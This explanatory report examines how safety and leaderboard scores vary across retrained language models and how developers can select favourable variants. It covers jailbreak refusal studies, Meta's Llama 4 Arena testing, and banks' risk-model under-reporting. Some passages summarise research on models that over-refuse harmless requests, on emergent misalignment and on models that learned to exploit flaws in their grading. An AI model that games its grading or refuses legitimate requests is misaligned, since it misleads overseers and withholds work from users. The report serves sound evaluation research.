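The data recipe accounts for an estimated 49% of the variance in the average rate (95% interval 12% to 70%), the pretraining run for 32% (16% to 59%) and the post-training seed for 19% (11% to 37%). The standard deviations around the average rate of 52.8% are 3.5 percentage points for the recipe, 2.7 for the pretraining run and 2.1 for the post-training seed.

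The correlation of 0.984 understates how useful post-training reruns are to a developer who only wants a better score. Four post-trained copies of one base model had average rates between 46.9% and 51.2%. In a side experiment with another model of the same size, OLMo 2 1B, Chang and colleagues changed only the seed of the last stage of post-training. With three different seeds, the model refused 55.6%, 50.9% and 49.9% of one set of jailbreaks. When they ran the first seed again, it refused 54.1%.

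The seed that refused the most jailbreaks also refused the most harmless requests. It refused 37.3% of one collection of them, while the other two seeds refused 30.9% and 29.7%. The twelve models for which Chang and colleagues list both rates show the same tendency, with a correlation of about 0.7 between the jailbreak failure rate and the share of harmless prompts answered among copies of the same base model. A developer who picks the seed with the best safety score will probably get a model that refuses more legitimate requests, and an audit of harmful requests doesn't measure those refusals.

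### What another candidate costs

Chang and colleagues report computing time in hours of use of one Nvidia H200 chip. A pretraining run used about 745 hours, post-training about 30, and generating and judging the responses about two. Twenty post-training reruns would therefore take about 600 hours, less than one new pretraining run. If the rates follow a bell curve, the best of the twenty would be about 3.9 points below the average. Twenty reruns of both stages would take about 15,500 hours, and the best would be about 6.4 points below the average. Rerunning only post-training would thus achieve about 60% of the improvement with 4% of the computing time.

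A developer who wants different failures, not just fewer, gains little from changing the post-training seed, and new pretraining runs quickly become expensive as models grow. Chang and colleagues cite Madaan and colleagues, who in 2025 pretrained ten models with seven billion parameters each. Each run took about 15,000 hours on the A100, an older Nvidia chip. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, each run would cost $30,000, which many companies could afford, but the largest open models have more than a hundred times as many parameters.

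Developers can also change which prompts fail without repeating pretraining, though this takes more than a new seed. Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples in the post-training data, which made up about 13% of its first stage, with examples from other public sources. Failure patterns had a correlation of only 0.558 between models from the same pretraining run with different safety data, well below the figure for two separate pretraining runs with the same safety data. The average failure rate on jailbreaks also fell from 49% to 25%. Nearly all of the change in pattern was on prompts from one collection, WildJailbreak, whose training examples were among those removed. On the other jailbreaks, the correlation was 0.821. The experiment may therefore overstate how much new safety data generally changes behaviour.

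A developer could also repeat only the end of pretraining. According to Chang and colleagues, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that branches of one pretraining run that differed only in the last 1% of the text differed in their refusal behaviour after identical post-training. A developer could produce many such branches for the price of one full run.

Repeating pretraining with the same seed still produces a noticeably different model. Chang and colleagues reran one DataDecide pretraining run twice with the same seed, starting weights and data order. After post-training, the average correlation between models from the three runs was 0.844, compared with 0.814 for different seeds and 0.985 for copies of one run. Graphics chips don't always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding. In a separate test, runs with the same seed already had slightly different weights after the first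 training step. By the end of pretraining, the first rerun was 94% as far from the original as a run with a different seed would be. Post-training is much more repeatable. Repeating it with the same base model and seed produced a pattern of failures indistinguishable from the original and changed refusal rates by at most 2.2 points. Recording the seed may help an auditor reproduce post-training, but not pretraining.

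### How far to trust the judge and the small models

The judge, a model called WildGuard, often misclassified refusals as compliance. Two authors labelled 400 responses by hand without seeing WildGuard's labels, and found that only 53% of the responses it had labelled as non-refusals were correctly labelled. It missed very few actual non-refusals. Correcting for these errors reduces the average failure rate from 52.8% to 27.8%.

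Chang and colleagues also repeated the analysis with a second judge, Qwen3Guard. The variance in the average rate then split very differently, with 23% due to the data recipe, 49% to the pretraining run and 28% to the post-training seed, but the correlations hardly changed, at 0.987, 0.842 and 0.815. In human labels for 1,200 responses from four models, copies of one run also resembled each other more than separate runs did, although the interval for the difference was wide (0.036 to 0.294). The finding about which prompts fail is therefore much better supported than the finding about what determines the average rate.

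Selection can also favour models that the judge scores wrongly. If a judge recognises some styles of refusal better than others, a developer who keeps the candidate with the lowest judged rate may get a model that is no safer but phrases its refusals in a style the judge recognises. Testing on more prompts wouldn't correct this, because the judge would keep making the same mistake.

The difference between sharing a pretraining run and sharing only the data also appeared in smaller models. It was 0.204 at 150 million parameters and 0.211 at 300 million, compared with 0.171 at one billion for the same recipe. The smaller models failed on 70% to 78% of the jailbreaks, which makes it hard to compare results across sizes. The experiments included no models above one billion parameters, and the post-training left out reinforcement learning, in which a model generates responses and training reinforces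 the ones that score well.

Models that fail on a quarter or half of all jailbreaks are also a poor guide to how much a well-defended model varies. If retraining changed the odds of failure by the same factors in a model that fails 5% of the time, the standard deviation between complete reruns would be at most about 0.7 percentage points, less than half the 1.5 points assumed in the calculation with twenty candidates. In a 400-prompt audit, only about a quarter of the variance in measured failure rates would then come from real differences between the models, so a model would pass more because of luck than because it was better.

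### Fine-tuning a finished model

Many companies fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on data for their own task, instead of training one from scratch. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two harmless datasets of general instructions. They repeated every run with five random seeds, then measured the share of 440 unsafe requests the model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

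That is a bigger gap than any Chang and colleagues found between post-training seeds, but it is the widest of about 40 comparisons, and random variation between responses may account for part of it. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured this variation by sending the same prompts to the same model repeatedly. Depending on the model, 12% to 24% of prompts drew both refusals and compliance at the usual level of randomness, and 5% to 12% did so even at the setting that should make responses repeatable. Some of these mixed results were due to errors by the judge. An auditor needs several responses per prompt to tell whether two models differ or their responses vary by chance.

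Measured safety also depends on the fine-tuning settings and the safety test. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on five datasets with four combinations of hyperparameters, and asked them 1,840 unsafe questions from several benchmarks. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer harmful responses than before on one benchmark and more on another. By choosing which benchmark to report, a developer could therefore truthfully say either that fine-tuning had made the model safer or that it hadn't.

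Some of the highest harm rates reflected judging errors rather than unsafe behaviour. Models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions often answered the unsafe questions with a single letter, and the judge labelled many of these letters unsafe even though they were useless to anyone. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring whether responses are coherent.

### Were the models equally capable?

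Multiplicity in the strict sense requires models that perform about equally well, and most of this evidence doesn't establish that. Chang and colleagues come close, since their base models' average score on ten standard benchmarks had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points across the seeds of a recipe, with a mean of 57.9% for the main recipe. But they don't report these scores for the 150 finished models whose refusals they compared. Fraser and colleagues compared their models' harmfulness but not their capability, and general instruction data has no standard accuracy test.

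Vishnubhotla and colleagues report both accuracy and harm. After ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics, their most accurate version of Llama-3.1-8B solved 68.5% of the problems and gave harmful responses to 6.9% of the unsafe questions. A version made with SafeLoRA, which adjusts the weight changes to preserve safety behaviour, solved 67.8% and gave harmful responses to 3.2%. Its accuracy was 1% lower in relative terms, and its harm rate was less than half as high. An auditor would have good reason to ask why a developer had submitted the first version. But the two versions come from different training methods, so comparing them doesn't show how much identical runs vary, and similar accuracy in mathematics doesn't show that they are equally good at other tasks.

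The clearest case of equally accurate models behaving differently comes from an older and much smaller kind of model. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model, with five seeds. Accuracy on a set of yes-or-no reading questions averaged 85%, with a standard deviation of 0.24 points, yet any two of the models gave different answers to about 5% of the questions. This is multiplicity in the strict sense, but the questions tested reading comprehension, not safety.

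### Larger models, agents and misalignment

Capability seems to be stable across reruns at larger model sizes. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated reinforcement learning on programming problems with three seeds. The 32-billion-parameter models solved 61.7% of the problems (standard deviation 0.5 points), and 17.3% of their attempts failed by exceeding a time or memory limit (standard deviation 1.3 points). The models thus varied somewhat more in how they failed than in how many problems they solved, although exceeding these limits isn't a safety failure.

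*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) also supports the importance of pretraining. It studied 32 cognitive biases, such as changing a decision because of irrelevant wording, in models with seven and 11 billion parameters. Models with the same pretrained base had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data, and the fine-tuning seed made only a small difference. New safety data has a large effect on refusals, probably because safety examples train refusal directly, whereas ordinary instruction data doesn't target any particular cognitive bias.

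For more serious misbehaviour, the best evidence concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested 12 open models with 8 to 671 billion parameters, using several seeds. Only two showed the effect consistently across seeds, and larger models were more susceptible. When models were fine-tuned on medical data, stopping early prevented untruthfulness from spreading in 67% of cases. The choice of checkpoint within a single run can therefore determine whether a model has the fault, and saving extra checkpoints takes almost no extra work.

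*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models fine-tuned on 13 datasets and found that models with the same misalignment score on a common set of questions could be misaligned in different ways. These differences came from the fine-tuning data, not random seeds, so a developer would need to vary the data to exploit them.

There is less evidence about models that act rather than only answer questions. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of faithful reasoning in models that choose when to act, repeated reinforcement learning with three seeds for each of two training objectives. When the objective was accuracy, its measure of behavioural dependence was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so even the direction of the effect depended on the seed. The variation between runs was larger than the difference between the two objectives. These results are a reason not to rely on a single run, but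 three runs per objective are too few for a good estimate of how much runs vary.

Safety results usually come with error bars based on the number of test questions. These show how precisely the test measured one model, but not how much the result would vary if the model were trained again. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), which compared misalignment in models that had learned to exploit flaws in their grading, accounts for this variation by also analysing each training run as a single observation. It had only four or five runs per condition, which was enough to detect large differences between training methods but not to describe the unusual runs that a developer might look for.

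*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) varied the learning schedule, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, to look for models that had learned a narrow task equally well but were better aligned outside it. It found no strong examples with a similar or lower training loss. The search covered only one fine-tuning task, so it leaves open whether different safety data or a new pretraining run would have produced such a model.

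## Llama 4 and the private testing of model variants on a public leaderboard

Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 is the best-documented case of a large developer submitting several variants of a language model to an outside evaluation. The evaluation was Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by how much people like their answers. It doesn't measure safety, but companies care about their rank, and outsiders learned a good deal about what the companies had submitted.

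### How votes become a ranking

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Only votes cast before the site reveals the names count towards the ranking, according to Arena, the current name of the leaderboard and its operators (previously LMSYS and then LMArena). The site fits the Bradley-Terry model to these votes, which gives each language model a strength β (beta) such that

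P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(β_j − β_i))

The published score is 1000 + (400/ln 10) × β. On this scale, a model should win about 64% of its contests against a model rated 100 points lower, and about 53% against one rated 20 points lower. Two models can be compared without a direct contest between them, because the fit uses their results against common opponents.

### The two Mavericks

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025 and let anyone download the weights. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised an Arena score of 1417 and attributed it to "an experimental chat version". That score put Maverick second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that the version on the Arena was not the one Meta had released. Meta's small print described the Arena version as "optimized for conversationality".

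Within days, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests and said it would add the public version to the leaderboard. In a statement reposted by Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to human voters. The model's answers in the published contests were long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons. On 12 April the public version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

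Many models had nearly the same score, so a fall of 30 places may have been less serious than it sounds. The released model also did better elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, a page of benchmark results, ranks it 15th of the 101 models tracked at the time. Style doesn't fully explain the experimental version's success, since that version dropped only from second to fifth when LMArena adjusted for features such as length and formatting.

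A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one "also performs well on LMArena". Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test sets, and said the uneven quality users saw came from implementations that still needed work. Those implementations could explain some of the complaints about Llama 4, but Meta had said that the Arena model was a different version.

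A few weeks later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in a podcast interview quoted by Willison that it had been "relatively easy" for the team to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top" of the Arena. He said the released version ranked lower because it had no such tuning.

In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. LeCun was a senior insider but probably didn't witness the testing. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he had said he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama.

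### Twenty-seven unnamed models

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of the Arena's testing practices, found many private models on the site besides the experimental Maverick. Its researchers collected 5,864 contests from the Arena between January and March 2025. In each they asked the unnamed models a question such as "Who are you?" and used the answers to work out which company had made them. They counted 27 private models from Meta on the main leaderboard, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images, for a total of 43. The researchers had also submitted private models of their own, made by Cohere, which competes on the Arena.

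Asking a model who made it is imperfect. The researchers could not match fourteen private models to a company, and some of LMArena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT. Meta's count may also be unusually high because the three months coincided with the run-up to Llama 4. More importantly, the researchers never saw the private models' scores. They could not tell how many of the 27 were candidates for the same release, or whether Meta chose the experimental Maverick because it had scored best.

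The Arena's operators had publicly disclosed that they allowed private testing. Under their March 2024 policy (LMSYS, 2024), the site would test an unreleased model anonymously, share the result privately with the company, and then remove the model. The company could also withdraw it earlier. *The Leaderboard Illusion* nevertheless calls the practice undisclosed. Its complaint is stronger when applied to testing several variants at once. In its reply to the study, Arena promised to "explicitly state" that every company could do this, which suggests that the earlier policy had not. LMArena's 2025 revision, *Chatbot Arena Policy*, added the statement.

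### Why the best score is too high

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the contests it is fitted to are a fair sample of how each language model performs. Suppose a company submits ten identical copies of a model. Each copy's score is its true strength plus luck in the prompts, opponents and voters it got. The company then withdraws all but the highest-scoring copy. The remaining votes look like an ordinary record of one model, but they are on the leaderboard only because they turned out well. The fit cannot correct for the nine missing records, so its confidence interval is centred on a score that is probably too high.

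*The Leaderboard Illusion* proves that the expected best of two or more such scores is always higher than the expected score of a single submission, provided the scores vary at all. The size of the gain is disputed. The paper's summary of its findings puts it at about 100 points for ten variants. According to *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note, the original simulation didn't use the Bradley-Terry model. It drew scores from a bell curve around 1200, and the result depended entirely on how wide the researchers had made the curve. *The Leaderboard Illusion* now describes a simulation that generates contests and fits the Bradley-Terry model to them, in which 20 variants raise the best score by about 50 points. The 100-point figure seems to be left over from the earlier version.

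The paper's appendix provides the information needed for a separate check. With n votes against evenly matched opponents, chance gives a score a standard deviation of about 347/√n, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. If the variants' true scores also differ, the variance of those true scores adds to the variance from chance. The table shows how far the highest measured score would exceed the variants' mean true score on average, assuming normal distributions and 3,000 votes for each variant.

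| Standard deviation of true scores | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 | Share due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points (identical variants) | 10 | 13 | 14 | 100% |
| 20 points | 32 | 42 | 47 | 9% |

The paper's own formula gives somewhat higher figures because its approximation overstates the maximum of a small group. For ten variants to produce a 100-point gain, their true scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, which is a large spread for versions of one model.

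Arena's estimate for pure luck, about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, is close to the first row. The disagreement is therefore mainly about the second row. Arena says that any sizeable gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counts the whole gain as bias. Arena is right that voters prefer the selected model, but the ranking can still mislead people who use it to compare companies. In one of the paper's simulations, a family of models with a lower average score overtook a stronger family because its maker could test several variants while the competitor submitted only one.

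### The live experiment

The researchers also tried this on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model that handles images, without telling the operators that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. That is true, but a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from this noise.

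They then submitted two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both finalists in Cohere's internal tests. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. If the published ranges are 95% intervals, the gap is a little over twice its standard error, so it is probably at least partly real. The experiment compared only two versions of one model, so it is weak evidence of how large such gaps usually are.

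This second pair is the closest example in the episode to model multiplicity in the strict sense, since each version did slightly better on some benchmarks and slightly worse on others. *The Leaderboard Illusion* says that developers commonly finish with several such candidates, which differ in their post-training or hyperparameters and perform about equally well overall. A developer therefore doesn't need to run a special search like the thousands of fits in the credit experiments. It can submit the candidates it already has to the evaluator and choose one based on the results.

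### What the operators changed

In its first public response, Arena said it published a score only for the model a company released. Willison objected that a company could still test dozens of models, release the one with the highest score, and leave the other results unpublished.

The operators' main remedy was to collect new votes. In their reply to the study, they promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, they would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release. New votes remove luck because the company can't select on results that don't exist yet, but they remove it only gradually if the old votes still count. A lucky 13 points from 3,000 test votes would shrink to about 8 after another 2,000 votes. More votes would not remove real differences between variants.

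Under a broader rule in place by 2026, any model tested anonymously and then released has a preliminary score until it receives enough fresh votes, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. The anonymous test can end after as few as 1,000 votes. At that point, chance gives a score a standard deviation of about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical variants would on average score 22 points too high. Arena's April 2026 policy still allows companies to test several variants before a release.

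*The Leaderboard Illusion* had recommended that the Arena go further by keeping every tested variant's score permanently visible, publishing the number of variants each company had tested, and limiting how many each company could test. The limit would have to apply to the whole company because the Arena can't verify the type or size of a model that it reaches only through an API. The operators' changes deal with lucky scores, but visitors to the leaderboard still can't see how many variants a company tried.

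### Selection, substitution and tuning

The Llama 4 affair, often described simply as gaming a benchmark, combined several practices, of which substitution is the best established. Meta advertised Maverick with one model's score and released a different model, though it disclosed this in the announcement. The Verge noted that the substitution wasn't explicitly against LMArena's rules.

Meta also tuned the experimental version for conversation, and Zuckerberg's remark shows that the team could tune a model specifically for the Arena. Tuning goes further than choosing among finished candidates, because it can produce behaviour that none of them has. According to LeCun, Meta also chose different models for different tests. If so, a reader who assumed the published results described one model would have credited it with a combination of strengths that no single model had.

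Meta had 27 private models on the main leaderboard and could see their scores. It probably selected among them by score, but nobody outside the company has shown how it used the scores. Even if Meta picked the best of the 27, that alone would not explain why the released version ranked 32nd, because the picked model would have kept most of its score on release.

Private testing can also help a company tune its models, because each test supplies prompts from Arena visitors, and testing more variants supplies more prompts. To measure the value of this data, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of a seven-billion-parameter Cohere model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training mix. The copies' win rates against Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from Arena visitors, were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the copies trained on Arena data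 did slightly worse than the one trained without it.

Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by a language model, so the results don't show how much a model would gain with human voters. The objection is fair, although the paper says ArenaHard's rankings correlate at 98.6% with the Arena's. The experiment still shows that a little training on the right kind of prompt can greatly improve a score without making the model better at other things.

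Machine-learning researchers have names for many of these practices, and *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) catalogues 44 of them. A "golden seed" is the random seed a researcher keeps after training with many. The paper cites a case in which the best of 10,000 seeds produced a spurious gain of 1.82% on an image-recognition test. "Benchmark hacking" means reporting the tests on which the developer's model wins, and the "file drawer" means leaving unfavourable results unpublished. "Whack-a-mole" means quietly fine-tuning away particular failures as they come to light, which would be especially troubling in a safety audit if the failures were symptoms of a wider problem.

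Leech and colleagues aim to show that these practices can happen, and do not estimate how common they are. They consider the argument that full reporting would make nearly all of these practices harmless, because readers could then account for the search. But modern training produces more records than most readers could analyse, and companies often keep their training data secret.

### From a leaderboard to a safety audit

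The Arena's scores measure voters' preferences, and no law required Meta to submit the model it released. A developer facing a safety audit may have more to lose by submitting one model and deploying another, especially if it has to certify in writing that the audited and deployed models are the same. Such a rule makes it relatively more attractive to select a variant that passes and deploy that one, since the developer can then certify truthfully.

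Outsiders also had unusually good evidence. Meta had published the released model's weights, so LMArena could enter that model in the same contests as the experimental one, whose answers it had kept for comparison. With a closed model, an auditor would have to compare the versions through the company's API or obtain the deployed weights. But researchers could not learn about the other 26 private models from the published weights. They found out about those only because the Arena showed its unnamed models to the public, which a confidential safety audit would not do.

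The Arena's private feedback is its closest parallel to a safety audit. A company could privately learn a variant's score, withdraw the variant, and then decide what to submit next. Developers could do the same in an audit if the auditor gave them private results and let them withdraw failed models. The size of the advantage in Arena points can't be applied to audits, because candidates may differ more or less in safety than in the appeal of their answers.

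Keeping a test secret helps prevent developers from tuning their models to it. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, models an evaluator who knows only some of the tasks that matter to society and a developer who trains its model to get the highest expected score. The paper proves that if the evaluator always uses a fixed, published set of tasks that leaves some out, the developer's best strategy can fall short of what would be best for society. If the evaluator instead draws a task at random from a private collection, the developer has reason to prepare for everything it thinks might come up, possibly including risks the evaluator doesn't know about.

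This protection wears off with repeated testing, as the developer learns what the evaluator tends to ask. Truong and colleagues give an upper limit on the resulting loss to society:

loss ≤ 4B × m / (m + F)

Here m is the number of tasks the developer has seen in past evaluations, F is the number of tasks that exist, and B is the largest difference in score that any two models could have on a task. The loss can never exceed B, so the limit guarantees nothing once m reaches a third of F. With 3,000 possible tasks and 100 revealed in each audit, that would happen after ten audits. Showing fewer tasks in each audit reveals them more slowly but makes the scores noisier, which makes it easier for a developer with many candidates to find one that scores well by chance.

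## Banks that choose their own risk models under supervision

Large banks submit their risk models to supervisors, whereas the companies on Chatbot Arena submitted their chatbots to a website. The supervisors must approve the models and can penalise a bank whose model proves wrong. Researchers can later compare the models' forecasts with actual losses, so banking provides unusually good evidence on whether supervised firms choose whichever defensible model favours them.

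A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have at stake, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank regulators, sets standards for how much capital banks need, and countries write them into law. Riskier loans need more:

required capital = 8% × risk weight × loan

Under the standard approach, a company loan without collateral usually has a risk weight of 100%, so a bank needs €8 of capital for a €100 loan. Since 2007, under the Basel II rules, a bank with approved internal models can instead estimate the probability that the borrower will default within a year. An estimate of 0.38% gives a risk weight of about 65%, which reduces the capital needed to about €5.20, and a lower estimate reduces it further.

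A bank that picks a lenient risk model still has the same loans, so it is more like an AI developer that picks a lenient safety test than one that picks among candidate language models. But a developer choosing among models, like the bank, has many defensible options and gains from picking the one that makes it look safest.

### Default estimates in Germany

Large German banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, because supervisors first had to approve the models for each portfolio. While a portfolio awaited approval, the bank reported default estimates for it, but these didn't affect the bank's capital requirement. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses this delay to compare a bank's estimates for approved portfolios, where low estimates saved it money, with its estimates for portfolios still awaiting approval. The data cover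 loans from 2008 to 2012 by the 45 German banks that adopted internal models.

| | Estimates set the capital requirement | Estimates had no effect on it |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated default rate | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average risk weight by the models' formula | 49.0% | 59.0% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

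Default estimates used to set capital requirements were below the actual default rate in all five years. Estimates that didn't affect capital were about right in the first year and slightly too high afterwards. Since the two groups contained different borrowers, Behn and colleagues also compared estimates for companies that had both kinds of loan from different banks. For the same company in the same year, estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they affected capital.

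This comparison rules out several innocent explanations. An unexpected recession would have made both sets of estimates too low, and the gap persisted during the recovery. Better risk management could legitimately lower a bank's capital requirement by making its loans safer, but these loans lost at least as much money as the others. The approved models were also somewhat better at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who wouldn't, so the gap wasn't due to cruder models. Banks with less capital, which had more to gain, also gave lower estimates for the same borrower.

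The understatement was greatest where it saved the most capital. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, the average estimated default rate was 0.06%, while the actual rate was 0.53%. Honest errors would produce part of this gap, because sorting loans by their estimates puts the underestimates in the lowest group. But honest errors would also make the highest estimates too high, and those were too low as well. By Behn and colleagues' rough calculation, using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

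It is less certain that the banks did this on purpose. When several banks honestly estimate a company's risk, the most optimistic one may offer the cheapest loan and win the business, so its estimate enters the records. Economists call this the winner's curse, and it selects favourable estimates without anyone intending it. Behn and colleagues can't exclude it, but they note that banks charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated, which suggests the banks knew the real risk. However, the researchers had to infer the interest rates from repayment patterns, and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

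The banks also don't seem to have relied mainly on choosing favourable models. The understatement was concentrated in new loans, and estimates for existing borrowers didn't fall when a portfolio moved to the new system. A bank couldn't change an approved model without permission, but some inputs, such as the quality of a company's management, were matters of judgement, and the bank could leave out bad news.

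Behn and colleagues do consider one form of model selection that would be hard to detect. Risk weights rise steeply at low default rates and more slowly at high ones, so a bank can save capital with a model that is too optimistic about safe borrowers and too pessimistic about risky ones. In this invented example, half the lending goes to each group:

| | Actual default rate | Capital per €100 | Model's estimate | Capital per €100 |
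|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer borrowers | 0.75% | €7.02 | 0.25% | €4.20 |
| Riskier borrowers | 2.00% | €9.74 | 2.50% | €10.36 |
| Average | 1.375% | €8.38 | 1.375% | €7.28 |

A supervisor who compares only the averages will find the model perfectly accurate, even though it reduces the bank's capital by 13%. This can only partly explain the German data, because the estimates there were also too low on average. An AI audit that reports a single average violation rate has the same weakness if some violations do much more harm than others.

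### Trading losses when capital is short

Banks also use internal models to estimate their trading risk. The usual measure is value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only a small share of days, such as one in 100. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. A bank that reports a low VaR needs less capital now but risks a penalty later if it has too many exceptions. *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) describes this trade-off.

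*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses 497 quarterly observations from 16 large American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013. It counts exceptions, the days when a bank's trading loss exceeds its reported 99% value-at-risk (VaR). With about 63 trading days in a quarter, an accurate model should produce 0.63 exceptions on average. The actual average was 0.54, but a bank whose capital ratio fell by one standard deviation had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. Begley and colleagues estimate that this corresponds to understating VaR by about 20%.

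If a bank short of capital simply took more risk, its reported VaR should rise and exceptions should stay at one day in 100. A bank could also have moved into new kinds of trading that it modelled badly, although the mix of risks stayed fairly stable. The analysis compares each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter, so neither lasting differences in skill nor a general market shock can explain the result. For the explanation to be innocent, a bank's model would have to get worse just when the bank is short of capital.

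To test for that, Begley and colleagues used a threshold in the rules. A bank with up to four exceptions in a year faces no penalty, while a bank with five or more faces closer scrutiny and a higher capital requirement. A bank that already has at least four from the past three quarters will probably cross the threshold anyway, so it has less reason to avoid another. Such banks had an average of 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with fewer than four. Near the threshold, the averages were 2.48 and 0.50. This supports the view that banks respond to incentives and makes honest error less likely, but it doesn't rule error out, because only 24 observations were above the threshold and a bad model would also produce exceptions in several quarters in a row.

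The study could not observe which modelling choices lowered reported risk. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected data on those choices and found that reported risk varies systematically with the simulation method, the holding period and the amount of historical data. Banks with little capital chose less conservative methods, though this link may not be causal. It is the closest evidence from banking to what Chou and colleagues call soft manipulation.

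The choice of data period can change a bank's VaR considerably. Suppose the standard deviation of a portfolio's daily returns was 1% over the past year and 2% in each of the two years before. A model that assumes returns follow a bell curve gives a VaR of 2.3% of the portfolio when fitted to the past year and 4.0% when fitted to all three years. The bank can defend using one year of data as more current, or three years as more complete.

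### JPMorgan's new model

Records from JPMorgan Chase's 2012 trading losses show how people inside a bank discuss such choices. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a 300-page report on the losses in March 2013. A letter to regulators from the subcommittee's chairman, Carl Levin, summarises the evidence (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2013).

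The losses came from the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits the bank didn't need for lending. In late 2011, senior management told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, the sum of its holdings after each is multiplied by its risk weight. The office's head of trading proposed model changes that would cut this total by an estimated $7 billion, and changes to the holdings that would cut it by only $2 billion.

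In January 2012, the office exceeded its own VaR limit and the bank-wide limit on four consecutive days. It rushed through approval of a new VaR model instead of reducing its positions. One of its analysts had built the model at the request of the head of trading, and it cut the office's reported VaR by 50% on the first day. By the end of March, the office's credit portfolio had tripled from its January size, and the trades lost at least $6.2 billion by the end of the year. The bank restored the old model in May, and the office's reported VaR nearly doubled.

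The office had a reasonable case for replacing the old model, which was probably too cautious. The analyst told investigators that losses should have exceeded the model's VaR on at least five days in 100 but hadn't done so once in the previous year. If days are independent, an accurate model would have about a three-in-a-million chance of producing such a year. But the Senate investigators found that the office wanted lower figures from the start, and the new model ran on spreadsheets with errors that understated risk. The office was therefore not choosing between two equally good models. The bank used the new model for internal limits and public filings, and a separate one for regulatory capital.

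The office could also lower its capital requirement without using a faulty model. Two models fed into the requirement, each covering a different group of positions. The same analyst suggested dividing the positions between them in whatever way gave the lowest requirement, and called the division "a matter of labeling". Colleagues told him not to put such proposals in writing. The bank let the office choose the initial division on this basis, but did not let it move positions afterward. An auditor who relies on a firm's documents may find little trace of a search for the most favorable result if employees avoid writing about it.

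At the end of February, another of the bank's models had estimated that the office could lose $6.3 billion in a bad year, but a senior risk manager dismissed this useful warning as "garbage". The bank's main regulator later found that the bank was using 40 VaR models that its own reviewers had rejected.

### How regulators limit the advantage

Back-testing compares a model's forecasts with what happened. For trading risk, supervisors count exceptions (days when losses exceed the reported VaR) over a year and set the capital requirement at a multiple of the reported VaR. The multiplier is 3 for up to four exceptions and rises to 4 for ten or more. This penalty alone is too small to deter a large understatement. A bank that reports 75% of its true VaR and has the highest multiplier needs the same capital as an honest bank with the same true VaR and the lowest multiplier, since 4 × 0.75 = 3.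 Supervisors can also demand more information and, in extreme cases, withdraw permission to use the model.

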